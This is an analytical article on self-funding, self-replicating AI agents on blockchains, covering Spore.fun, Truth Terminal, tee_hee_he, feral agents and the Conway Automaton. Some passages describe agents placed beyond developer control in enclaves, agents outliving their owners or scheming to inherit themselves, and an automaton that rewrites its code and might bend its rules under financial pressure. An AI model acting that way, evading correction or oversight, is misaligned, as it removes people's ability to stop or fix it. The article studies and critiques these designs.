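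The money comes from supporters, who buy NFTs for 0.08 to 0.1 ether each. Each NFT is an artwork based on photographs of the forest floor and corresponds to a cell of about 9.5 by 12.4 metres on a map of the forest, but it gives the buyer no ownership of the ground. Owners may trade their NFTs freely, but to have a say they must lock them and so become members of a DAO called the Community Council. The association must carry out the council's resolutions as long as they are lawful and fit the project's mission. The association also has ordinary members, who identify themselves, pay €50 a year, and appoint and oversee the board.

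People therefore make the decisions that the white paper left to a program. Kolling told The Elysian that the group needed to build a community that would stay interested and contribute time and money. Seidler defended the change, saying that collective ownership is "the closest to non-ownership" for protecting something from outside influence. This is partly right, because members of such an association have no shares in its land that they could sell. But the project's motto, "for all, owned by none", is not literally true, since the association owns the land.

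This partly answers the objections of Jacobs and Utting, who had also complained that the automated forest bypassed discussion among its human caretakers. The new forest doesn't have to be logged to pay for its freedom, and its caretakers can argue about what to do with it. It is still property, though, and its protection depends more on that than on the blockchain. A July 2026 talk, *Building a DAO Within German Law* (Seidler, 2026), covered alternatives such as foundations and how others might use the model without a blockchain.

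Funding may prove harder than governance. The association can sell the NFT for each cell only once. A hectare has about 85 cells, which bring in roughly 6.8 ether at 0.08 ether each. After that, the association needs fees, donations or new land to divide into cells, so it has to keep finding supporters, as a Plantoid does. The birches and alders would keep growing if the money ran out, but the association could go bankrupt, and its creditors could force the sale of the land to somebody who wanted the timber.

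## Contracts and agents that reproduce when people buy their tokens

An artist has to build each new Plantoid, and a forest can expand only if somebody sells it land. Software can copy itself for little more than the cost of the computation. Two experiments have tied this copying to sales. On an Ethereum test network, smart contracts sold drawings and used the proceeds to copy themselves. In Spore.fun, AI agents issued cryptocurrencies and reproduced when the currencies reached a high enough market value. Both experiments come from artificial life, a field that tries to create lifelike processes in software and machines. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes them as part of a movement to put evolving, self-funding agents on blockchains.

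### Drawings for sale

Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) wanted to create artificial agents that live for themselves and not as tools for humans. They worked at the company Alternative Machine and wrote their paper, *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, in 2022 for an artificial life conference. Each agent is a smart contract that uses ether as "a kind of energy", since every computation on Ethereum costs gas, a fee paid in ether.

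The contract stores a genome, from which its code computes a picture of a branching tree. The method, taken from the biologist Richard Dawkins's program Biomorph, draws a line, splits it into branches, then applies the same rule to each branch, so a few numbers can describe an elaborate shape. This saves money because storage on Ethereum is expensive. Masumori and colleagues added colour and line thickness. Many NFTs only link to an image on an ordinary server, but these contracts compute the image themselves, so it doesn't depend on anyone maintaining a server.

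The agent makes NFTs of its picture and sells them. Marketplaces such as OpenSea did not let contracts list items for sale directly, so the agent sells through a function in its own code, and anyone who offers more than its price can buy. The team set up a website to make buying easier, but buyers can also deal with the contract directly. The ether from each sale goes into the agent's balance. When the balance reaches a level the paper doesn't specify, the agent can make a copy of itself with a mutated genome. The offspring differs from its parent in looks and, according to the paper, in behaviour.

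Each agent is a small contract that holds its own genome and runs instructions from a "logic contract" that all the agents share. The team chose this design because it was the cheapest way to copy agents that they tested, but it limits what can evolve. A mutation can change an agent's tree but not the shared instructions for selling and copying, so no descendant could evolve a new way to earn money. In a bacterium, by contrast, the genes for the copying machinery can mutate too.

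### Paying strangers to start the program

An agent with enough ether to pay for an offspring still can't start copying itself, because a contract runs only when a transaction reaches it. According to *Ethereum accounts*, only an account with a private key can start a transaction, so someone outside the contract has to send one.

Masumori and colleagues solved this by having the agent pay whoever calls it. The agent refunds the caller's gas and adds something on top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a copy takes 200,000 units of gas at 12 gwei each:

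200,000 × 12 = 2,400,000 gwei = 0.0024 ether

If the agent pays out 0.003 ether, the caller makes a profit of 0.0006 ether. The caller doesn't need to be interested in artificial life, and could be a person or a bot that searches the blockchain for such rewards. But the reward has to keep up with the price of gas. At 20 gwei per unit, the same call would cost 0.004 ether, so nobody would make it for a reward of 0.003.

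The caller decides when the code runs but not what it does. If the agent has too little ether, for example, it won't replicate however often people call it. This is better than relying on the creators to press a button every day, because any stranger can call the code instead. However, the agent pays a small commission for this independence each time it acts.

The team wrote that after deployment it would not control the agents and would be "on equal footing with them". It could run the sales website or collect rewards for triggering copies, but so could anyone else. This is plausible, since a contract's code can't change after deployment and no private key controls it. But the claim holds only if the code gives the team no special powers, such as a function for withdrawing the balance. People who buy the NFTs own pictures of an agent and have no claim on the agent or its ether.

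### 225 agents on a network that closed

In 2022 the team deployed the system on Rinkeby, a test network where developers try out contracts before using them on Ethereum itself. Ether on a test network has no market value, and websites called faucets give it away. The paper shows a family tree of 225 agents and reports that the system worked well.

The 225 agents are good evidence that the copying mechanism works but weak evidence about selection, because buyers gave up nothing of value for the drawings. The paper also doesn't identify the buyers, so it is unclear how many sales were to people outside the team.

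Masumori and colleagues planned to launch a final version on the main Ethereum network in time for the 2022 conference. There seems to be no report in English or Japanese that they did, and the text they posted in 2024 still describes the launch as a plan. As far as is known, these agents never earned real money.

The 225 agents existed only on the ledger of Rinkeby, which has since shut down. The Ethereum Foundation said in its *Ropsten Shutdown Announcement* (2022) that Rinkeby would stay live until mid-2023 so that developers could move to newer networks. In May 2023 Alchemy, a company that connects applications to blockchains, announced in *Turned off Ropsten, Kovan, and Rinkeby on Ethereum* (2023) that it had switched off its access and that the foundation would shut Rinkeby down entirely on 1 June. Somebody with a copy of the ledger could deploy contracts with the same genomes elsewhere,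 but there is no sign that anyone has.

The agents therefore stopped because their network closed, regardless of how much ether they held. Running out of ether would only have paused an agent's copying, since a sale could let it start again even years later. The paper describes no way for an agent to die, so unpopular agents would have fewer offspring than popular ones but would continue to exist.

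Some researchers have described blockchains as permanent habitats. Suzuki cites a 2024 paper by Hu and Fangting that calls the blockchain an "unstoppable artificialized nature". Masumori and colleagues were more careful, writing that a blockchain will never stop as long as the people who maintain it have an incentive to continue. That incentive was missing on Rinkeby, where the ether was worthless. It is much stronger on the main network, but an agent there would need customers willing to spend real money.

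### Coins instead of drawings

Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala Network, a project that rents out computers with enclaves, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents", and it attracted real money. Each agent is a program built around a large language model and runs in an enclave, which is supposed to prevent people from obtaining the agent's private key. The software framework, Eliza, gives the agent a memory and the ability to plan.

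A new agent first issues a cryptocurrency on Pump.fun, a service for launching "meme coins", whose value depends mainly on jokes and attention. It then opens an account on the social network X to post memes, announce prices and reply to people. The proceeds from the token go into a treasury meant to pay the rent for the enclave.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the project using four months of posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its developers. They report that an agent could reproduce when its token reached a "fully diluted valuation" of $500,000. This is the current price multiplied by the total number of tokens. The token of the original agent, SPORE, has a maximum supply of 1 billion according to the price-data site FXEmpire, so the price it needed was:

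$500,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = $0.0005 per token

This can happen without anyone paying the agent $500,000. A few small purchases can raise the price, and the calculation applies that price to every token, including those no one has tried to sell. On 18 May 2025, for example, SPORE had a market value of $1.1 million, while the agent's wallet held $114,072.45. An agent in the Ethereum experiment, by contrast, must have the ether in its balance before it can copy itself.

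The sources give different rules for when an agent dies. In Hu and Rong's account, an agent that doesn't reach the $500,000 target within a set period, such as 14 days, destroys itself, and any money left goes to a communal treasury. In *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025), an agent dies if its valuation falls below a certain level, and its parent gets the remaining assets. Under either rule, an agent that can afford its enclave could still be shut down because its token is too cheap.

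### Thirteen descendants

The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve. Hu and Rong count six agents in the next generation, then four, then one, for a total of 13 descendants. Chaffer and colleagues say a parent could have two offspring, but Adam and Eve would then have had at most four between them, so the limit can't have applied throughout.

By May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original agent was alive. Hu and Rong don't give each descendant's lifespan, but they note that a full life cycle could end within hours.

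The offspring inherited a file of behavioural settings, which the project calls a genome. The settings include how often the agent posts, the style of its prompts and its thresholds for putting money into trading pools. When an agent reproduces, the software is supposed to copy this file, change some settings at random, and give the new agent its own wallet and token. All the agents used the same language model, so these mutations could alter their habits but not their underlying abilities.

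But Hu and Rong also say that Adam and Eve had identical genetic code. If so, the first reproduction produced two clones. They came to differ because they had different conversations online and stored them in memory. When a developer suggested adding "community DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong call this "cultural speciation", although they say the posts were a language model's outputs and not signs of conscious intent.

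"Speciation" seems too strong a word. Two copies of a chatbot with different conversation histories will often answer the same question differently, and such a difference matters for evolution only if offspring inherit it. Here a person, Tong, ensured that they would by writing a memo, "Adam-left / Eve-right", that set separate rules for the two families. Adam's descendants were to launch their tokens without protection from hostile bots, in the hope of a few spectacular successes. Eve's would accept human proposals for their DNA, cap each person's contribution, and reserve fixed parts of their treasuries for trading, running costs and a share of the profits for their parent.

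### What people had to do

In practice, people did a good deal more than watch, although the project's motto was "AI must be created only by AI" and Hu and Rong write that its design restricted people to the role of spectators.

Much of their work was a response to "snipers", bots that buy new tokens before anyone else can. Pump.fun sells a new token at a price that rises as people buy, so the earliest buyers pay the least. The snipers watched the wallets that paid for the launches and bought up the initial supply in the same block of transactions as the launch, leaving little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong say that the snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but the original agent survived, so they may mean the first attempts to launch offspring.

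The developers hurriedly wrote a patch that divided the money among seven launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This annoyed legitimate buyers, who called it a "pre-announced rug", after the "rug pull", a scam in which a token's creators take the money and disappear. In the next version, the agent created one token after another and dropped any whose early trading looked suspicious. It published a token's address only when the buyers seemed genuine.

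The programmers noticed the problem and rewrote the software between generations. Hu and Rong describe the agents as adapting and compare this to an arms race between predators and prey, but it was ordinary software maintenance rather than evolution, because no agent acquired a defence by mutation and passed it on.

People could also interfere in other ways. Online trolls repeated an insult so often that it entered an agent's memory and the agent began to use it. According to Chaffer and colleagues, token holders voted on the characteristics and purpose of an agent's offspring. X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend bots it considers manipulative. The developers could also terminate any agent with a "kill switch". Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need so much protection are evolving in the wild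 or in a "heavily curated, albeit dangerous, digital terrarium".

### Beauty, novelty and hype

Suzuki calls human purchases the "fitness signal" in the Ethereum experiment, meaning they determine which agents reproduce. But purchases can cause evolution only if the agents differ in ways that affect sales and their offspring inherit those differences.

The Ethereum contracts are well designed for this. The genome determines the drawing, people buy the drawing, and the money pays for a copy of the genome. The contract stores the genome and the NFT only shows the tree that grows from it, so Suzuki's term for the inherited part, "NFT-encoded phenotype", isn't quite right. The process is similar to Dawkins's program, in which a person picks the most appealing drawing to breed from, except that here many people can choose, and each has to pay.

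The traits that spread would depend on why people buy. If they buy the trees they find beautiful, beautiful trees will become more common. If they collect unusual trees, a rare shape will have an advantage only while it stays rare, which would help to preserve variety. If they hope to resell, they will choose what they expect other people to want. Most buyers of terra0's Flowertokens kept them in the hope of a higher price, so speculation might well have mattered more than looks on the main network. Purchases on Rinkeby can't show whether it would have, because the drawings there were effectively free. The number of offspring would also be a poor measure of popularity, because agents don't die and older ones have had longer to find buyers.

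In Spore.fun the link between inheritance and success is much weaker. One unit of a token is the same as any other, so buyers can't prefer it for its looks. They might like the agent's personality, but one of the developers Hu and Rong interviewed said the market was "so hot" that people put large sums into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed, when buyers had hardly had time to read anything the two had written. Since Adam and Eve were genetically identical, the success of one over the other couldn't have favoured any particular genome.

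In Spore.fun, the market determined which tokens reached $500,000, but the designers picked that number and decided that reaching it would lead to reproduction. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, is therefore only partly right that selection in Spore.fun comes from the external environment, including markets and online attention, and not from predefined benchmarks.

Hu and Rong think hype influenced the agents' fate more than any trait in their original design. They see some promise in this, because earlier artificial life programs such as Tierra ran in closed worlds and eventually stopped producing anything new, whereas human traders keep doing unexpected things. But an unpredictable environment is not enough. If a token does well because it launched in a good week, the agent has nothing useful to pass on, and its offspring will fail when the excitement ends.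 The generations of two, six, four and one are consistent with a short-lived craze, though with only 13 descendants it is hard to tell selection from luck.

### Customers and speculators

Neither experiment shows that an agent can earn enough from useful work to fund its offspring. The Ethereum contracts came closer in principle because they sold drawings, which buyers could enjoy even if the price never rose. But the team apparently never launched them on the main network, so nobody knows whether enough people would have bought the drawings to cover the gas fees.

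The original Spore.fun agent wrote more than 17,000 posts between January and April 2025, all but 946 of them replies to other accounts. The posts were free to read, and Hu and Rong don't report that anyone paid the agent for a service. Some readers may have found the posts entertaining, which is arguably useful work. Buyers got a token that they might be able to resell for more. Some of them made large profits, and others presumably lost money.

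The original agent seems to have funded itself, at least for a time, because speculators' money could pay for its enclave. Hu and Rong report that the self-funding mechanism worked as designed, but they don't say how much rent the agent paid, so one can't calculate how long the $114,072.45 in its wallet would have lasted.

The income is less dependable than payment for a service. A file-storage program like Maxwell's StorJ could expect customers as long as people had files to store and its prices were competitive. Demand for a meme coin can disappear even if the agent behind it works as before. According to Mobula, another price-data site, SPORE's price peaked at $0.0534 on 6 January 2025, which valued the whole supply at about $53 million. On 9 May 2026 FXEmpire put SPORE's market value at $148,995. That was a fall of more than 99 per cent, to less than a third of what an agent needs to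 reproduce.

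## Who holds the keys of a language model with a wallet

Meme coins also brought a fortune to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. It became known as the first AI crypto millionaire, but it couldn't spend any of the money by itself. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, approved its posts and managed its wallet. The developers of a smaller experiment, tee_hee_he, tried to lock themselves out of their agent's accounts for a week.

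### Truth Terminal's millions

In March 2024, Ayrey left two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other. Over more than 9,000 conversations, they produced a joke religion based on an obscene internet meme. According to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey trained a version of Meta's Llama model partly on these chat logs and gave it an X account that June.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was an early follower of the bot. It told him it needed money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey, and on 9 July he sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin, which he called a no-strings-attached grant. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin — it endorsed GOAT* (2024), Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, who could change the bot's code or terminate it at any moment. The claim about what Andreessen knew is a guess, but Ayrey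 did have those powers.

On 10 October an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new meme coin, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). Ayrey told the BBC that he asked the model several times whether it backed the coin, got a yes each time, and approved a post endorsing it. Neither Ayrey nor the bot had created the coin. Its total value later reached $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires. Other people made thousands more coins in the bot's honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping the attention would raise their price. The wallet's holdings peaked at more than $66 million in early 2025, almost all of it in such gifts. Selling them all at once would probably have brought in much less, and their value has since fallen a long way.

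Ayrey told the BBC in October 2025 that the bot still could not post without him. It drafts replies, and if a draft looks harmful, he asks for more options and picks the one closest to what the model seems to want. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described this to Agnew as selecting branches from the model's output. The model writes the words, but it is hard to know how much of the bot's personality comes from Ayrey's choices.

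People also controlled the money. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* noted that the bot could not sign transactions. Ayrey said in a statement, reported in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, that he managed the wallet and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. After hackers took over his personal X account in October 2024, the team moved the bot's funds to new wallets, which it could do only because it had the keys. By December, payments needed approval from Ayrey and other members of a council. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reported a private sale of another meme coin, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

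*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) is therefore wrong to say that Truth Terminal independently manages its X account and wallet. There were good reasons not to give it that control. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. It also repeatedly offered Ayrey all its meme coins. If it could have signed its own payments, it might have given everything away.

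Ayrey has tried to put the money into a legal entity. Pirate Wires reported that in January 2025 he set up a foundation to let the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. This is apparently the Truth Collective, which the BBC later described as a planned non-profit that would own the bot's wallets and intellectual property until an AI can legally own property. Solana Compass found the "legal container" still listed as in progress on the project's roadmap, and there seems to be no 2026 report that Ayrey has completed it.

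Truth Terminal does not appear to need the money in its wallet to keep running. Ayrey runs it through Upward Spiral, a lab funded by two venture firms and a private backer. The bot could presumably continue with an empty wallet for as long as he supported it.

### A week without human passwords

Members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, built tee_hee_he to show that an agent could prove nobody was secretly operating it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* contrasts it with Truth Terminal, whose operator may have relayed the model's words faithfully, though outsiders had no way to check. Even a developer who promises not to interfere still knows the password and could use it.

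The agent went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Software inside an enclave generated the private key for the agent's Ethereum wallet and changed the passwords of its email and X accounts to ones the developers couldn't see. The hardware also produced a signed certificate identifying the code in the enclave, so outsiders could compare that code with the published version. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

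After seven days, the program would reveal the account credentials to the developers so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the agent's exclusive control temporary. It is unclear from the announcement whether the credentials included the wallet's key.

Even during that week the agent relied on several companies and people. Intel made the chip and vouched for the certificate, which would be worthless if someone broke the chip's protection. Phala acknowledged that outsiders could not yet rebuild all the underlying software exactly, and so could not fully confirm that it matched the published source. The developers could unplug the only machine running the agent, and X could suspend its account.

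The language model was another weakness because it ran outside the enclave. The agent sent its queries through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to AI models, and the team trusted OpenRouter to run them faithfully. A dishonest OpenRouter employee could in principle have replaced the model's answers, and so written the agent's posts without learning its password.

Nous Research wrote that an AI without such a certificate is "just a sophisticated puppet", but the certificate doesn't show how much the agent decides for itself. A program that posted a random proverb every half hour could also get one.

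Thirty-four minutes after the announcement, somebody launched a meme coin called TEE, which reached a valuation of $45 million. Phala said the certificate made it easy to verify that the agent and the coin were unconnected. The certificate could help to show that the agent's code had not issued the coin, but it could not show who had, or whether any of the developers had bought some. The developers said they were not affiliated with any token.

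For a week, tee_hee_he came closer than Truth Terminal to owning itself in practice, but there is no evidence that it funded itself. Hu and colleagues credit the experiment with "economic self-sustainability", which seems unfounded because the announcement mentions no income and no bills that the agent paid.

### Why builders distrust people with keys

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying such agents and analysed ten recorded talks, most of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference. The main motive they found was distrust of the people and companies that would otherwise be in control. A developer at a blockchain risk organisation said that people trust an agent with its own keys because its coins "won't be dumped", meaning that no insider will suddenly sell them all. Another developer said that AIs would not trick people as humans do. The creator of a social app gave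 the more practical reason that nobody would have to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

An enclave can prevent a developer from selling an agent's coins, but the agent can still sell them if its code allows it. The claim that AIs don't trick people is even weaker, and Hu and colleagues themselves list deception and errors among the known problems of language models. They describe a dilemma in which tamper-proof infrastructure prevents people from correcting an unreliable decision-maker.

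Two interviewees also feared that an agent with a wallet and a social media account could quickly mobilise both people and money. Another concern came from an interviewee who managed at a financial software company, who objected that the models and platforms were still centralised, so the agent as a whole was not really decentralised. In one of the recorded talks, Buterin recommended "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". This gives people a bigger role than his 2014 definition of a DAO, which put them at the edges.

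Most agents with tokens are far from independent. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports that people had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, but that contributors to Virtuals and a similar project said genuine autonomous execution was rare. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) likewise places agents that pay for their own operations from blockchain revenue in one of the sparsest areas of the field.

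### Who could take the money or stop the agent

The main ways of holding an agent's key differ more in who can take the money than in who can stop the agent:

| Who holds the key | Who could take the money | Who could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One person | That person, or anybody who steals the key | That person, by cutting off its money; the server's operator; the model's provider |
| An enclave | Nobody directly, but possibly somebody who can change the code, break the chip or manipulate the model | The machine's operator; the model's provider |
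| Several people who must sign together | Enough of them acting together | Enough of them refusing to pay its bills; the server's operator; the model's provider |

A person can keep control without approving every payment. *Agentic wallet contracts*, from the documentation of the TON blockchain, describes a wallet in which the agent has an "operator key" for making payments and a person has a separate owner key. The owner can withdraw the money or cancel the operator key at any time. *Toward Web 4.0* calls agents fully autonomous if they manage their own funds and sign transactions without human approval. An agent using this TON wallet can sign without approval, but it keeps the money only as long as the owner allows.

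An enclave protects the money from the developers only if they can't replace the program inside it. One developer told Hu and colleagues in an interview that his company offered three ways to control updates: a single key, several signatures or the votes of a DAO. With the first option, whoever has the key could install a new version that sends them the money. The money is also lost if the only machine with the wallet's key breaks.

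Requiring several signatures protects a wallet against a single thief, but the money can be frozen if too many signers are missing. If a wallet has seven signers and needs four signatures, four dishonest signers could empty it. Losing four signers would freeze it, because only three would be left. Raising the requirement to six makes theft harder, but then two lost keys are enough to freeze the money.

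None of these arrangements guarantees that the agent will keep running. Suzuki, who built a small experimental agent of his own on a blockchain test network, acknowledges that an operator could halt or even seize it, because a single host has custody of it. Hu and colleagues add that a model provider can stop an agent instantly by banning its account. Using a downloadable model reduces the agent's dependence on a provider, but the agent still needs a computer to run the model on.

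### Agents that outlive their owners

People can also lose control of an agent when its owner dies or loses the keys, or when the members of the DAO that owns it stop taking part. The ledger records none of these events, and an agent that can sign for itself goes on trading and paying its bills unsupervised. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes these cases and calls the agents "feralized", after domestic animals that have gone wild. Once abandoned, such an agent owns itself in practice, though heirs may have a legal claim to it.

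What happens after an agent's owner dies depends on who had the keys. If the owner had the only key, the money is frozen. With an arrangement like TON's, the agent's operator key would presumably keep working, but nobody could cancel it. An agent whose key is in an enclave might not be affected until something required a human, such as a contract with a server company. If several people have to sign, the survivors can carry on as long as enough of them are left.

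Hu and Fangting say that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die, and that anybody could revive it decades later by sending it money. This is plausible for a smart contract, but a language model agent on a rented machine is more fragile, because the host may delete its memory and its only key when the payments stop. Hu and Fangting suggest that websites could still delist abandoned agents, and that issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to ordinary money, could freeze their funds.

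They also apply the old legal rule that a wild animal belongs to whoever captures it. In their scenario, bounty hunters would come to own abandoned agents by funding them again or taking over their keys. To prevent abandonment, they invent an Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. If no heir came forward, a community would vote on a new owner.

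Hu and Fangting then looked for ways to defeat their own standard. A thief could forge proof of death and inherit a living person's agents, and an heir to a valuable agent would have a motive for murder. An agent could also hire people to pose as its owner and heir, and so inherit itself. The standard would bind only agents whose developers chose to adopt it. All this is speculative design, and they don't document a real agent that has outlived its owner and gone feral.

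Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, propose making such agents on purpose. A person would write a will during a long interview with an AI, and after their death an agent would receive the money they had set aside and carry out their instructions indefinitely. It would spend no more than the yield on its endowment. If it needed $1,200 a year for computing and the endowment earned 4 per cent, it would need:

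$1,200 ÷ 0.04 = $30,000

If the yield fell to 2 per cent, the same endowment would provide $600 a year, and the agent would have to do less or find more money. Relatives or strangers could add to the endowment. One participant whose family venerates its ancestors liked the idea that grandchildren could send cryptocurrency as an offering, which the ancestor's agent would spend on its computing. Hu and Long's website only drafts and simulates these wills, so none of its agents has inherited any money.

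## The Conway Automaton, an agent that stops when it cannot pay

The Conway Automaton is an open-source AI agent that starts with whatever money its creator gives it and then has to earn its running costs or stop, whereas an agent with an endowment can run for years without a customer. The developer Sigil Wen released it in February 2026 and announced it on X on 17 February as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. The name refers to the mathematician John Horton Conway, whose Game of Life produces elaborate patterns from a few simple rules.

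### Wallet, prompt and loop

To start an automaton, a person downloads Wen's code and runs it. The program generates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway's servers, so the agent needs no email address or bank card. The program then asks the person (the "creator" in the documentation) for a name, a wallet address and a "genesis prompt", which is the agent's starting instruction. A creator might tell the agent to earn money by checking websites for broken links.

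From then on the agent repeats a loop of thinking, acting and observing, according to the project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*. Each turn, the software gives a language model the agent's name, balance and conversation history. The model decides what to do and calls a tool, which might run a command, register a web domain or send a payment. The result goes into the next turn. The agent can also rewrite most of its code while running, and it maintains a file called SOUL.md describing what it is becoming.

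Between turns, a smaller program called the heartbeat checks the balance and runs scheduled tasks. Heartbeats had become common in early 2026 through OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that each heartbeat uses inference, so people who left an agent running overnight could wake up to a large bill. Wen's idea was to have the agent pay the bill. Christopher notes that none of the components was new, and that Conway's contribution was to connect them under the rule that an agent must earn enough to keep running.

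One of those components is x402, a payment method named after error code 402. The web's designers reserved that code for "payment required" in the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) describes the steps. A program requests a service, and the server responds with code 402 and a price. The program then repeats the request with a signed stablecoin payment, and the server checks the payment and provides the service. No person has to open an account or approve the purchase.

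Someone else may also be able to spend the agent's money. The documentation gives creators "full audit rights" and a command for adding funds, but does not mention an enclave. A creator who runs the program on their own computer can presumably read the private key and empty the wallet. An automaton could therefore fund itself without owning itself, even in practice, unless its creator had given up access to the machine.

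### Four tiers and a rule about dying

The agent's behaviour depends on its balance of prepaid credits, which the software divides into four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses one of the most capable models, with a fast heartbeat |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops tasks it can do without |
| Critical | Uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of income |
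| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Conway Research writes of the last tier, "This is not a punishment. It is physics." *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, by the research group COAI Research, replies that it is a deliberately engineered incentive. Both have a point. Servers do cost money, and the bills come from companies that sell computing. But somebody decided that this program should pay its own bill, whereas most programs run at their owners' expense, and the creator can still top up the balance. None of this settles whether a stopped automaton has died in anything like a biological sense.

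An automaton can copy itself only if it has money to spare, as in the Ethereum drawing experiment. It rents a new virtual machine, puts money into the child's wallet, writes a genesis prompt for the child and starts it running. The parent chooses what to tell the child, so changes between generations can be deliberate, unlike the random mutations in Spore.fun.

Every automaton comes with a "constitution" of three laws, which its copies inherit. The first forbids harming people, deceiving them, stealing, breaking into other systems, and acting when unsure whether an action would do harm. This law overrides every other aim, including survival. The second requires the agent to live by honest work that others pay for voluntarily, and to "accept death rather than violate Law One". The third forbids it to deny what it is, but allows it to withhold its strategy and its prompt from strangers.

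The rule about accepting death addresses Adam Back's old worry about self-funding programs that break into other people's machines. An agent about to run out of money has the strongest motive to do something like this, and in the critical tier the software instructs it to look for any path to revenue.

COAI Research doubts that a written rule is enough. The agent cannot edit the file that contains the laws, but it can change much of the code around it, and the model has to interpret words such as "harm" and "genuine value" for itself. A model under financial pressure might choose a convenient interpretation. COAI Research bases this argument on incentives and research on other systems, and doesn't cite an automaton that has broken its laws. The argument is still reasonable, because preventing a model from editing a rule doesn't make the model follow it.

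### The landlord and the model makers

Automatons run on Conway Cloud, which rents out virtual machines and access to language models in exchange for stablecoins. At launch, it offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Even an automaton that pays all its bills therefore depends on Wen's project for its virtual machine and on a handful of companies for its models. Wen wrote in the documentation that he had bought more physical servers to make room for new agents.

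In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time and that the agents used them up within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. It is unclear how much of this the agents paid back. Conway had announced no funding and no corporate entity, so its infrastructure for AI that needs no human seems to have depended for a while on Wen's personal credit.

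Three days after the launch, Christopher wrote that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at a meaningful scale. The idea of machines buying services from machines had more support. The internet company Cloudflare had already added x402 so that agents could pay for tools and content. It is harder for an agent to buy the computer it runs on, because most hosting companies want to know who their customer is.

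### Breaking even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a formal condition for an agent that pays its own way. They define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without needing continuing human participation. It is self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs over the same period:

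E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. Inference is the cost of running the language model. Tools are other paid services, such as a search engine. Servers include storage, and transactions are the fees for cryptocurrency payments. Retries are the money spent on failed attempts, which is easy to forget when multiplying the price of one job by the number of jobs.

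Suppose an agent spends $20 a week on inference, $5 on tools, $10 on its server, $1 on transaction fees and $6 on failed attempts. These numbers are invented, but they add up to $42 a week, or $6 a day. If the agent earns $10.50 a week, or $1.50 a day, it covers a quarter of its costs. The rest comes out of its savings:

$50 ÷ ($6 − $1.50) ≈ 11 days

If it can cut its costs to $2 a day without losing any income, the same $50 lasts much longer:

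$50 ÷ ($2 − $1.50) = 100 days

The reasoning behind the low-compute tier is that a small saving makes a big difference when income nearly covers costs. But a cheaper model may also do worse work and so earn less. If income fell to $1 a day, the money would last 50 days instead of 100. Some costs are also hard to cut. Reducing the $20 for inference by 90 per cent would still leave a weekly bill of $24, mostly for the server and tools.

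How long the agent lasts also depends on when it starts saving. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, published by Tiphis and apparently written by the agent itself, describes an automaton called Fortune Cat. It switches to low-compute mode when its credits fall below $1 and sends distress signals below 10 cents. With these thresholds, the agent in the example would spend its first $49 in about 11 days and its last dollar over two more, so it would stop after 13 days. To get anywhere near 100 days, it would have to economise from the start.

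Meeting the condition on average doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose the agent costs $6 a day to run and has a single customer who pays $98 every two weeks, or $7 a day. If it starts with $50, it runs out of money on the ninth day, before the first payment arrives. Qu and colleagues say that an agent needs reserves to absorb bad luck and failures. A human freelancer might ask the landlord for another week, but a program that stops at zero has no such option unless somebody lends it money.

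### Shops that Claude runs

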